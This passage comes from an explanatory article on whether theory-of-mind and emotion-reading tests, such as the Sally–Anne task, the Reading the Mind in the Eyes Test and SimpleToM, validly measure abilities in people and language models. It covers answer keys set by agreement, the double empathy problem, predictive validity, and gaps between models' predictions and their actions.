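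These findings apply only partly to theory of mind tests. A personality question, such as whether one is inventive, has no correct answer, so a response is meaningful only through its relation to other responses and to behavior. Theory of mind tests, like other ability tests, do have correct answers. If a calculator took an arithmetic test 100 times, its scores would not vary and a researcher could not estimate factor loadings, but this would not show that the calculator can't add. Similarly, a lack of variation in a model's correct answers is not evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

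The warning about inferring other abilities from a test score does apply to models. A child who does well in arithmetic will probably learn algebra more quickly, but a calculator's accuracy in arithmetic doesn't imply that it can learn algebra. Similarly, a child's false-belief score may indicate how well she understands a quarrel or a secret, because these abilities develop together in children. A researcher would have to establish separately whether they are related in models.

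The same warning applies to comparisons between models. Sühr and colleagues note that developers train models to different degrees on different material, so an item may be easier for one model than for another for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If one company has trained its model on thousands of Sally–Anne stories and another hasn't, a ten-point difference in their scores could come entirely from the intercepts.

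### Fifteen chats as fifteen participants

Strachan and colleagues gave each test to about 50 people and counted fifteen chats with the same model as participants. The people's results give some idea of how other people would do, while the chats show only how that model would do in another chat.

Suppose a model's scores vary from chat to chat with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of its average score is about 2.6 points after 15 chats (10/√15) and about 0.26 points after 1,500. The extra chats make the estimate for that model on those stories very precise, but they provide no information about other models and little about how the model would do on new stories.

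When runs of a model stand in for participants, the researcher can also choose how much they differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at zero the answers hardly vary. Peereboom and colleagues drew a different temperature between 0 and 1 for each run to create variation. They point out that nobody has settled whether a model is more like a population, since it learned from the writing of many people, or like one average individual. If it is like an individual, they add, more runs would not help to validate a test, because "no instrument can be validated on a single individual".

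Researchers could instead treat each model as one participant and test many models. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but developers had adapted many of them from a few original models. Researchers have no agreed way to draw a representative sample from a collection like this, which changes every month as new models are added.

A large sample can therefore mislead. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 model "agents" in two strategic games. The agents were repeated runs of just four models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model. In one game, Gemini earned less than people did (p < 10⁻⁶³). Gemini 2.0 Flash would almost certainly earn less again under the same conditions, but the result is not evidence of how the next Gemini model would perform.

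A researcher can still compare one model with a population of people. "This version of GPT-4 scored above the average of these adults on these stories" is a clear claim, and fifteen chats can support it. Problems arise when a claim leaves out the model version, the group of adults or the stories. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human* (2026) reports that GPT-4 performs comparably to adult humans, and treats this as a reasonable starting point for using models to measure people's psychology. GPT-4's low score on the faux pas test doesn't fit that summary.

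### What it means to match a six-year-old

Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds is an age-equivalent claim, which describes a score by the age at which children typically reach it. Besides the difference in scoring rules, the comparison mixes two kinds of percentage. GPT-4's 75% was the share of tasks that one model solved, whereas figures for children are usually the share of children who pass. If 75% of six-year-olds pass a false-belief task, three quarters of them may pass such tasks almost every time and the rest almost never, so a score of 75% may not be typical of any child.

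The age also depends on which study is used for comparison. Interpolating between the midpoints of the two older age groups in Wimmer and Perner's 1983 study puts 75% at about six and a half years. But the preschoolers who took the Sally–Anne task in 1985 scored above 75% at an average age of four and a half, which would make 75% the score of a younger child. *Understanding Large Language Models* adds that the expression of theory of mind varies between cultures, so the age would also depend on where the children grew up.

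When a model's score is given as a human age, people tend to assume the model has other abilities typical of that age. A six-year-old who passes false-belief tasks can also play hide-and-seek, keep a simple secret and notice that a friend is upset. These abilities usually occur together in children, but a model's abilities can be very uneven. For instance, the models of late 2025 did very well on most of CogToM's older kinds of question and very badly on its percept questions, which makes it hard to assign them a human age.

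### Tasks with an objectively right answer

A defender of the tests can reply that much of this doesn't matter when a question has an objectively right answer. The right answer to the Sally question is the basket, whether a person or a model is answering. A model that gets 95% of a large, varied set of new stories right will probably get about 95% of similar stories right, and a researcher can establish this without human scores. Researchers need measurement invariance to say that a model has as much of an ability as a person, but not to say that it can do a task.

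Sühr and colleagues conclude that AI needs its own tests, but agree that shared tests are useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two standard image-recognition tests from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which makes comparisons between models and people less dependable.

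Sohail and colleagues used objectively scored games to compare AI models with people. In one, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to the player's habits and anticipates how the player will react. Players earn points by predicting the employer's choices, so nobody needs to judge their answers. GPT-5, tested in 2025, did about as well as the 67 human players, while Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 did worse.

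The team then told those three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. All three earned more, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were at chance and Gemini's were worse, yet Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often also earned more, so some of the improvement may have come from being less predictable. The points measured success in the game objectively, but they did not show whether a model had succeeded by understanding its opponent.

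Sohail and colleagues compared the players' choices with several mathematical models of how someone might play. People best matched a model in which players consider how their own choices will influence the employer. The comparison uses the whole sequence of choices, so it can distinguish players who earn the same number of points in different ways.

The comparison with people also differed between the games. In the second, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than 184 people. People played the inspection game in person and rock-paper-scissors online, so the difference could come from the game, the setting or the participants.

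## Who decides which answer is correct

In the inspection game, a player's prediction is correct if it matches the employer's next move. The Sally–Anne story leaves almost as little doubt about the correct answer, no matter how many people get it wrong.

Many other questions about minds have no such fact to settle them. A photograph of a pair of eyes does not establish whether the person felt playful or only amused, and whether a remark about curtains is rude depends on what people in a particular place consider rude. For such questions, test-makers usually count as correct the answer that most members of some group choose. A single test can include both kinds of question. In the faux pas test, the story establishes whether the curtains were new, but whether the visitor should have kept quiet depends on local manners.

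Psychologists have argued most about answers fixed by agreement in the case of the Eyes Test.

### How the Eyes Test got its answers

Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues took the photographs for the 2001 version from magazines. For each photograph, they picked a "correct" word and three wrong ones, then tried the item on eight judges. An item passed if at least five judges chose the intended word and no more than two chose the same wrong one. The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an article by several of the test's critics, explains that the team changed the words of any item that failed and tried it on new judges, until 40 items had passed.

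The team then gave the 40 items to 225 people. They kept an item if at least 50% chose the intended word and no more than 25% chose any one of the others, which left the 36 items in use today. In this procedure, the team did not check what the people in the magazines had been thinking or feeling, or ask the judges to describe the eyes in their own words.

Some items fail the same rule when other researchers apply it. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) checked nine large sets of English-language results and found at least one failing item in seven. Item 10 failed in six sets and item 17 in five. *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) found that the most popular answer to item 17 in an American sample of 484 adults was not the one in the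 key.

*Test-retest reliability of the 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes' test* (Fernández-Abascal, Cabello and colleagues, 2013) reports results from 358 students in Spain who took a Spanish version. On item 19, 39% chose the keyed word and 36% chose another word. The researchers, who included Baron-Cohen, suggested that the item might be ambiguous, or difficult and therefore useful. Both explanations would be plausible on a test with a factual key, because a question can be hard and still have a correct answer. If most three-year-olds get the Sally–Anne question wrong, the answer is still the basket. But when agreement is the only thing that makes an answer correct, there is no basis for saying that an item most people get "wrong" has a correct answer.

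In one study in China, more than 60% of participants chose a word for a photograph that was wrong according to the answer key, and fewer than 30% chose the keyed word. The researchers changed the key to match the majority, which was consistent because the original answer had also been set by agreement. But the same answer to the same photograph is now right in one country and wrong in another, even though what the person in the magazine photograph felt has not changed.

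### Agreement that depends on the options

People choose the keyed word about 70% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. But when researchers in a 2019 study showed people the photographs without any answer options, fewer than 10% of the replies were similar in meaning to the keyed word.

Part of this drop is unsurprising, because recognising "contemplative" in a list is easier than coming up with it. But only about 40% of the replies matched even the valence of the keyed word (positive, negative or neutral). Matching valence doesn't require an unusual word, so this result is better evidence that much of the agreement comes from the answer options.

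One photograph in the test has four options, "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", and "distrustful" is scored as correct. When a 2011 study asked people to rate the same photograph without the words, their average rating was positive. Test-takers who choose "distrustful" may therefore just find it the least bad of four bad descriptions. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions From Visual and Textual Data* reprints the original instructions, which tell people to pick the most suitable word even if more than one seems to apply.

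Agreement can be a reasonable basis for deciding which answer is correct. Words mean what speakers broadly agree they mean, and facial expressions are partly signals, so it is useful to know how most people read a raised eyebrow. An answer key based on agreement can support the claim that someone reads expressions as most people do, but it can't show that they know what the photographed person felt.

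### What Eyes Test scores measure

Wendy Higgins and colleagues also reviewed 1,461 studies that used the test, looking for six kinds of evidence that its scores were valid, including reliability, agreement with other tests and differences between groups. They found that 63% of the studies reported none of the six and that the evidence in the others was often poor. Only 13 studies had examined whether the 36 items belong together, and none gave clear evidence that they do.

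Adding 36 answers into one score assumes that they largely reflect one ability. If they do, people who get one item right should be more likely to get the others right. In a 2025 analysis, Higgins and colleagues tested two models on the nine sets of results, which came from samples of 558 to 9,267 people. The first model had a single ability behind all the items, as the test's makers intended, while the second had separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions, which many researchers score separately.

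Neither model fitted any of the nine sets well. On one common index, where 0.95 is the usual threshold for a good fit, the single-ability model scored between 0.46 and 0.86. Other indices looked acceptable in most of the sets, but weak correlations between items can make the fit look better on those indices and worse on the first one, so the correlations themselves are clearer evidence. In the typical set, the average correlation between two items was 0.12. Olderbak and colleagues found an average of 0.08, and correlations were little higher between items that shared a keyed word, so getting one "cautious" photograph right hardly predicted getting the other one right.

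Careless test-takers could also weaken the correlations, but they probably aren't the main cause. Eight easy items had more than 75% correct answers in all nine sets, which would be unlikely if many people were clicking at random. Higgins and colleagues think a single-ability model is still the most suitable one available for the test, but they also think the ability influences the answers too little for the total score to be very useful.

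The Eyes Test may measure emotion recognition, if it measures anything. *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion* (Oakley, Brewer and colleagues, 2016) compared 19 autistic adults with 23 non-autistic adults who had similar levels of alexithymia. The two groups scored almost the same, at 26.3 and 26.7 out of 36. When the researchers instead divided everyone by alexithymia, the 14 people with severe alexithymia scored 24.7 and the others 27.4.

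The same people watched a fifteen-minute film of four characters socialising and answered questions about what the characters thought, felt and intended. The autistic group scored lower on this test, at 31.2 out of 45 compared with 35.7, and alexithymia made no significant difference. Oakley and colleagues concluded that the Eyes Test measures emotion recognition, not theory of mind.

Their sample was small, and a later study found the reverse pattern. In *Alexithymia and Social Cognition in the General Population* (2026), people with more alexithymic traits did worse on the film test, but alexithymia did not predict Eyes Test scores. The Eyes Test was unusually unreliable in that sample, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

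The definition of theory of mind is also disputed. Oakley and colleagues acknowledge that recognising an emotion could count as theory of mind, since an emotion is a mental state, but they argue that either ability can be impaired without the other. Young adults with conduct disorder tend to do badly on the Eyes Test but about as well as others on different theory of mind tests, and some people with dementia show the opposite pattern. These findings support reporting the two abilities separately, whatever they are called.

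Vocabulary also matters. Olderbak and colleagues selected a shorter set of items that was more internally consistent than the full 36, and found that scores on it were strongly related to vocabulary. A test-taker who doesn't know "despondent" or "aghast" can read the eyes correctly and still choose the wrong word. The test comes with a glossary for this reason, though a definition may not convey how a word differs from others with similar meanings.

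Defenders of the Eyes Test point to its stability. Fernández-Abascal and colleagues retested their Spanish students after a year, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.63. The average score rose only slightly, from 27.18 to 27.24. The US National Institute of Mental Health also lists the test among the best current options for measuring how people understand mental states. Many studies have found lower average scores in autistic people and people with schizophrenia.

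The stability is good evidence that the scores aren't just noise, but it doesn't show what they measure, since vocabulary is also stable over a year. The scores are also not stable enough for judging individuals. The Spanish students' scores typically changed by up to six points in either direction, while the autistic group's average of 21.9 in the 2001 study was only about four points below that of the lowest-scoring comparison group.

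### The double empathy problem

The panels that chose the Eyes Test's answers came from the general population, so most members were presumably not autistic. If autistic and non-autistic people express themselves differently, the answer key could reflect how non-autistic people read each other. An autistic person's low score might then reflect a mismatch between the groups, and non-autistic people might do just as badly on a test based on autistic people's expressions and judgments.

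In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton made a broader argument of this kind, which he called the double empathy problem. *The social self* quotes his definition of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". This means that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both have failed to understand. Observers tend to blame the autistic person because non-autistic people seldom have such trouble with one another. Milton based the idea on his own experience, other people's accounts and a small amount of interview research, and experiments came later.

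Several experiments support the claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people. *Do you feel me?*, a 2024 article on how accurately people read each other's feelings, describes a study in which non-autistic observers recognised emotions less well in photographs of autistic faces than in photographs of non-autistic ones. But autistic observers read the autistic faces just as poorly, so belonging to the same group did not help. Studies of movement fit the theory better, because each group predicted the actions of its own members more accurately.

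The signs of a good conversation may also differ between autistic and non-autistic people. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults* (2025), non-autistic pairs feel more rapport when they look at each other and make small responses such as "mm-hm", while autistic pairs feel more rapport when they do this less. A test that treats eye contact as a sign of interest would therefore mark the wrong answer as correct for autistic pairs.

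A stronger version of the theory predicts that people communicate better within their own group. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 by having 72 adults pass a story along chains, each person retelling it to the next. Chains of autistic people passed on as many details as chains of non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost details faster and their members felt less rapport.

After registering their predictions, Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas (*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, 2025). Each chain of six people passed on both a fictional story and a factual passage.

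This time the mixed chains did no worse. A model in which chain type made no difference explained the story results about 8 times as well as one in which it did, and the factual passage results about 125 times as well. On the story, autistic chains lost details slightly faster than non-autistic ones, which nobody had predicted. The rapport results did not follow the theory either. People in non-autistic chains reported the most rapport, and people in autistic chains reported about as little as those in mixed chains.

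Crompton and colleagues suggest that the larger sample was more varied in age, gender and ethnicity, and that these differences may have mattered more than autism. Some autistic participants may also have worked hard to fit in. The larger study is much stronger evidence than the first, and it counts against both the prediction that mixed pairs pass on information less well and the idea that autistic people are generally poor at communicating. It is weaker evidence about how well people understand minds, because someone can retell a passage accurately without working out what the listener thinks or feels.

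Evidence from observers' ratings is mixed too. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students videos of pairs getting to know each other. The students tended to rate non-autistic people and their conversations most favourably. Jones and colleagues took the ratings of pairs with one autistic and one non-autistic person as support for the double empathy problem, but a general preference for non-autistic manners would explain part of the pattern.

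In *The double empathy problem* (2024), Lucy Livingston, who had earlier studied compensation in autism, and her colleagues argue that the theory is poorly defined and that researchers confuse it with several other ideas. In The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, they add that the research has concentrated on autism and neglected other differences between people, such as gender. Bollen and van Grunsven reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that the theory is an urgently needed alternative to autism research they consider mistaken and unjust.

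*All the workplace is a stage* (2026) suggests that autistic and other neurodivergent people may feel bound by non-autistic norms even with one another, which could explain why conversations within a group may not go more smoothly than conversations between groups. This is plausible, but a theory that can explain both an advantage within groups and the lack of one must also make another prediction that could fail. LaCroix demanded the same of the theory that autistic people lack theory of mind.

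The objection to the Eyes Test's answer key depends only on the claim that non-autistic people sometimes misread autistic people. If they do, agreement among non-autistic people is not enough to establish what an autistic person feels, even if another autistic person would have done no better.

### GPT-4o and the Eyes Test

Models that accept images can take the Eyes Test directly. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, averaged 90% over 100 runs in February 2025, compared with an average of 71% for 17,680 people.

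The photographs and answers have been in circulation for over twenty years, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. This is less likely for a newer test, published in April 2024, because GPT-4o's training material ends in October 2023. *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* (Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues, 2024) presents 37 colour photographs of people of several races, with simpler words. GPT-4o averaged 83% on it in Akben and colleagues' study, and 9,295 people averaged 62%. The answer key also has a firmer basis, because it refers to the expression that the person in the photograph was posing. But that person may not have felt the emotion they were trying to express.

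Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, found that GPT-4o's advantage over people disappeared when the photographs were upside down. On the original Eyes Test, inverting the photographs lowered people's accuracy by about 15% and GPT-4o's by more than 50%. On the multiracial test, GPT-4o's accuracy with inverted photographs fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

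A score below chance means GPT-4o was consistently misreading the faces. For example, it often labelled an upside-down "threatening" face "scared", the mistake people made least often. This is weak evidence about theory of mind, because OpenAI warns that its models have trouble with rotated images of any kind. But it does suggest that GPT-4o reached its answers differently from people, even where its upright scores were higher than theirs.

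GPT-4o also did better on White faces than on others, while the people in the study did about equally well on both. An average score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone using the model to read faces.

Akben and colleagues also compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4o runs. They drew between 5 and 90 people or runs at random and took the most popular answer to each item as the group's answer. The groups of people did better. Different people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a vote, while runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistake.

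On the original Eyes Test, however, item selection partly guarantees this result. Baron-Cohen's team kept an item only if at least half of their 225 people chose the keyed word, so a large enough group of similar people will get nearly every item right by voting. In the Spanish results, for example, the average student answered 75.5% of the items correctly, but the most popular answer matched the key on all 36, including item 19.

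This also helps explain how a model can beat most people. Someone who always gives the most popular answer would have scored 100% in Spain, so GPT-4o's 90% puts it between a typical person and a perfect predictor of what most people choose. GPT-4o is evidently skilled at matching words to faces the way people do, but its score doesn't show that it understands the people in the photographs better than the 17,680 human test-takers did.

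### Answers from a majority or from another model

Tests that use stories instead of faces can have the same problem. Suppose 100 people read a story and 52 say that a remark in it was rude. A benchmark that uses the majority's answer as its key will mark "not rude" as wrong, although nearly half of the readers would then fail. The item measures whether a model agrees with a slim majority. Asking the model what share of readers would find the remark rude, and comparing its estimate with 52%, would be more informative.

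Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs*. They argue that studies of whether models can read emotions from images disagree partly because the tests overlook plausible answers and leave out context.

Test-makers can also discard disputed items, as the CogToM team did with some items on which its student annotators disagreed. This makes the answer key more dependable, but it leaves the test with fewer of the ambiguous situations in which people most need to think about what someone else means.

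Other benchmarks use a model to write or mark the answers. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new items for each test, and the researchers gave the old and new versions to 467 people. Without this step, a model's score on the new items might show only that its answers match ChatGPT-4's.

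CoMMET relies on Gemini models at both stages. Chen and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge because its marks agreed closely with those of human experts. That is good evidence that it marks clear replies correctly, but overall agreement can be high even if the judge often marks unclear replies wrongly. If 90% of replies are clear and the judge gets all of those right, it could mark half of the unclear ones wrongly and still agree with the experts 95% of the time.

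Mistakes of this kind may also favour some models over others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, comes from the same company as the judge, and related models may interpret an ambiguous story in the same way. Having people or a second company's model mark the answers would show whether this affects the ranking.

Low human scores can be a sign that the answer key is wrong. In one set of CoMMET results, adults got 84% of the stories about beliefs right, but only 25% of those that combined beliefs and desires. The 25% figure may rest on just a few stories, and the combination could also be hard. But when most of the adults' answers disagree with a key that a model helped produce, someone should check the key before concluding that the adults were wrong.

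### Whether "not enough information" is an error

On the Eyes Test, GPT-4o sometimes replied that it could not tell the emotion from the eyes alone. Strachan and colleagues recorded these replies as missing, and if a run contained nothing else, they discarded it and ran the test again. Human participants had to click one of the four words, so they could not decline to answer. A year earlier, Strachan and colleagues had counted similar replies from GPT-4 on the faux pas test as wrong.

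Whether the reply is a mistake depends on the item. It is a mistake for the Sally–Anne story, which contains everything needed to answer. The curtains story doesn't state what the visitor knew, so the reply is literally true, but it misses an inference that most readers make easily. They infer that the visitor didn't know the friend had just chosen the curtains, because few people would insult them knowing that.

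On the Eyes Test, a reply that doesn't pick any of the listed words is often the most accurate one available. If fewer than 10% of people's own descriptions match the key, the photographs evidently don't contain enough information to identify the keyed state without the list. A model that replies this way hasn't followed the instruction to pick a word, but that isn't a failure to understand minds.

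Accepting every "cannot tell" reply would let a model avoid all errors by never choosing an answer. A researcher can instead give one point for a correct choice, none for "cannot tell" and minus a third of a point for a wrong choice. With four options, random guessing then averages zero, because a guesser gains a point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point the rest of the time. Replying "cannot tell" therefore scores the same as guessing on average, but a model that can tell the answer scores lower if it declines to choose.

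### What most people would say and what one person feels

A model can correctly predict what most people would say about a face and still be wrong about the person. If a man is frowning because he is concentrating, but 70% of observers say he is angry, then "angry" is the correct answer on a test scored by observer agreement. Researchers who study *empathic accuracy* avoid this by asking the person what they were thinking or feeling at a given moment and comparing the answer with observers' guesses.

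The two standards diverge most for people who differ from the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of non-autistic people who look away during a conversation are uncomfortable, but only 30% of autistic people are. In a group that is 95% non-autistic, a model that always infers discomfort will be right 77.5% of the time overall (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30%), but only 30% of the time for the autistic people. Testing the model against what most observers say could hide even these errors, because the observers may make the same inference.

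A person's own report of what they feel can also be wrong. People sometimes conceal their feelings, and those with alexithymia may have trouble identifying them. A researcher can ask more than once, or compare the report with what the person does afterwards. For a tutoring program that has to judge whether a pupil is confused, even an imperfect report from the pupil is better evidence than a vote among strangers looking at her face.

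## Whether test scores predict social behaviour

Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast an outcome outside the test, such as how well a child gets on with classmates. Strictly, the outcome should be measured after the test, but researchers often use the term when they measure both at about the same time.

Anyone who uses a test score to predict what a person or model will do is relying on the test's predictive validity. A test can measure theory of mind well and still predict behaviour badly, because behaviour also depends on motives, habits and other people. For example, a girl who knows which remark will hurt her brother may avoid it, or she may say it because she wants to hurt him.

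### Scores and social life in people

Baron-Cohen has described theory of mind as the basic machinery for social engagement. Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue that if the tests measure that machinery, scores should predict how people behave socially. They list dozens of studies in which scores did not significantly predict autistic traits, empathy, everyday social skills or relations with peers. The largest samples were 1,513 adults for autistic traits, 484 adults for empathy, 398 children for social skills and 263 children for peer relations. Baron-Cohen's own group used machine learning to divide 395 autistic adults into those who did well on the Eyes Test and those who did badly. The two groups did not differ in autistic traits, empathy or severity of symptoms. Only language ability was reliably associated with the test scores.

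Small samples may again have hidden a weak relationship. Gernsbacher and Yergeau give the sizes of eleven samples for everyday social skills, and the median is 97 people. If the true correlation were 0.19, a study of 97 people would miss it slightly more than half the time. The result from the study of 398 children is harder to explain this way, because a study of that size would miss such a correlation only about 3% of the time.

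Meta-analyses, which pool results whether or not they are significant, find small positive links between children's theory of mind scores and their social behaviour. Virginia Slaughter and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of 2,096 children and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind scores and popularity with peers. Kana Imuta and colleagues (2016) found the same correlation with helping, sharing and comforting across 76 studies of 6,432 children. At that correlation, a child who scores in the top half has roughly a 56% chance of being in the top half for popularity, compared with 44% for a child in the bottom half. This supports a claim about large groups but predicts one child's behaviour poorly.

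The behaviour measures may also be flawed. Studies often assess empathy with questionnaires, and people judge their own social understanding badly. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite a survey in which eight out of ten American college students rated their theory of mind as better than average. They use the survey to criticise questionnaires in which parents rate their autistic children, but it also weakens any result they list that depends on self-ratings.

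The blog post *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* replies that many of the listed studies tested only non-autistic people, in whom the tests may work differently. All eleven samples for everyday social skills were non-autistic, so this objection removes much of the evidence about autistic people, but it does not defend using the tests on the general population. The post also notes that some autistic traits, such as repetitive behaviour, have no obvious connection with taking another person's perspective, so a test could be valid without predicting them.

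The post's most damaging point is that some of the cited studies did find a link. One, by Catherine Jones and colleagues (2018), concluded that theory of mind in autistic adolescents was directly related to their autistic symptoms. The evidence on autistic traits is therefore mixed, and the post accepts that different tests may predict different traits or none.

### Trials that taught theory of mind

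Correlations can't show whether better theory of mind improves a child's social life or the reverse. A trial that teaches theory of mind to a randomly chosen half of the children can distinguish the two. Sander Begeer and colleagues ran such a trial in 2011 with 40 autistic children aged 8 to 13, who either had 16 weeks of training or stayed on a waiting list. The trained children improved on the more conceptual questions of a theory of mind test, but not in their own ratings of their empathy or their parents' ratings of their social behaviour. With about 20 children in each group, the trial could have missed a small or moderate improvement.

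In 2015 Begeer's team ran a shorter programme with 97 children and got somewhat better results. Test scores rose, and parents reported more behaviour that reflected theory of mind and fewer autistic traits. But neither parents nor teachers reported better social skills in general. The parents knew whether their child had received the training, which may have influenced their answers.

Sue Fletcher-Watson and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials, with 695 participants, for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2014. They found some evidence that autistic people can learn theory of mind or the skills that lead up to it, but little evidence that the gains last or carry over to other settings. They rated much of the evidence as low quality.

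Scores may have risen more than behaviour because the lessons taught children to answer test-like questions, or because the children learned something real about minds but had been held back by other things. Anxiety, the pace of a playground conversation and the attitudes of classmates can limit a child who understands other people well. The trials don't show which explanation is right, but they give a reason to doubt that raising a score will change behaviour. The same doubt applies when a developer trains a model on theory of mind questions and reports a higher score.

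### Literal and functional theory of mind

*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do or answer questions about what they think. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Most tests for models measure only literal theory of mind.

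In their experiments, the literal measure was the share of a partner's moves that the model predicted correctly. The functional measure was regret, the reward a model loses by not playing the best possible response to its partner:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − reward received)

The simplest experiment was rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move in all 100 rounds. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who always wins has a regret of 0 per round, and one who chooses at random has an average regret of 1. The researchers asked the model to predict its partner's move and to choose its own in separate prompts. They also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best response to its prediction. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that learns by counting what happened in earlier rounds.

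| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 predicted "rock" more than nine times out of ten but played little better than at random. The distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, won nearly every round but was often wrong when asked what its partner would do. It did much worse against a partner that adapted to its play, with a regret of 0.91 per round. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither predicting a partner's moves nor playing well against that partner implies the other.

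This game is weak evidence about minds, though. A partner that always plays rock needs no beliefs or desires, and the counting program beat that partner without representing any. Even when the researchers told another model, Llama-3 70B, its partner's next move, the model's regret was 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising the reward. The model had nothing left to infer about the partner, so the remaining losses must have come from how it chose its reply.

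Riemer and colleagues say that researchers take it for granted that people act consistently on their predictions of others. That may be true in a game as simple as this one. But the small correlations and the training trials suggest that in everyday social life people, like models, can answer one way and act another.

### SimpleToM and the moldy crisps

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) test this separation with questions about everyday situations. Each of their 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one story, a tube of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The story never says that she can't see inside the tube,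 so the model has to infer this.

The table shows results for five of the 21 models. A model that guesses would score 50% on each question.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
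| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model consistently judged characters by facts they did not have. GPT-4o's written reasoning shows how this happens. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and the model is asked what her neighbour will do. GPT-4o reasoned that a snake is dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

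Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knew helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on the behaviour question and from 24.9% to 84.1% on the judgment question. GPT-4o's score rose to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgment. When the prompt also told the models to think carefully about what each person was aware of, both averaged about 95% or more across the three questions. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less.

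The scores in the first column may overstate the models' understanding, because the main character is unaware in every story and "no" is always the right answer to the first question. Meta's Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 91.8% on it, while the version with 3 billion scored 62.1%. A habit of answering "no" would explain that result better than superior social understanding in the smaller model. Similarly, "reasonable" is always the right judgment, so a model that tends to disapprove whenever a story mentions mould or snakes will score badly. Matched stories in which Mary sees the mould before she pays would show how much of the gap comes from such habits. Habits don't seem to be the whole explanation, since the models changed their answers when reminders in the prompt drew attention to what the character knew.

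Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test in October 2026 with three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on what the character knew, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. Gu and colleagues, who scored the model's written answers, had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for a version of the same model. Saxena and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Both studies found a gap between the first score and the other two, but its size seems to depend on the scoring method.

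Saxena and colleagues ask whether such models lack an ability or have it but fail to use it. A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, which suggests that it had the ability but wasn't using it. Showing it one solved example from a similar story raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score to 14.0%, so an improvement on one question does not guarantee better use of beliefs in general. The gap was much smaller on another test set, and on a third, one model was better at applying mental states than at identifying them.

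The problem persisted in GPT-5, a leading model of mid-2025. GPT-5 also scored lower on both applied questions than o1-preview, a model from a year earlier, so newer models do not always do better. GPT-5's result does not show how the frontier models of late 2026 would do.

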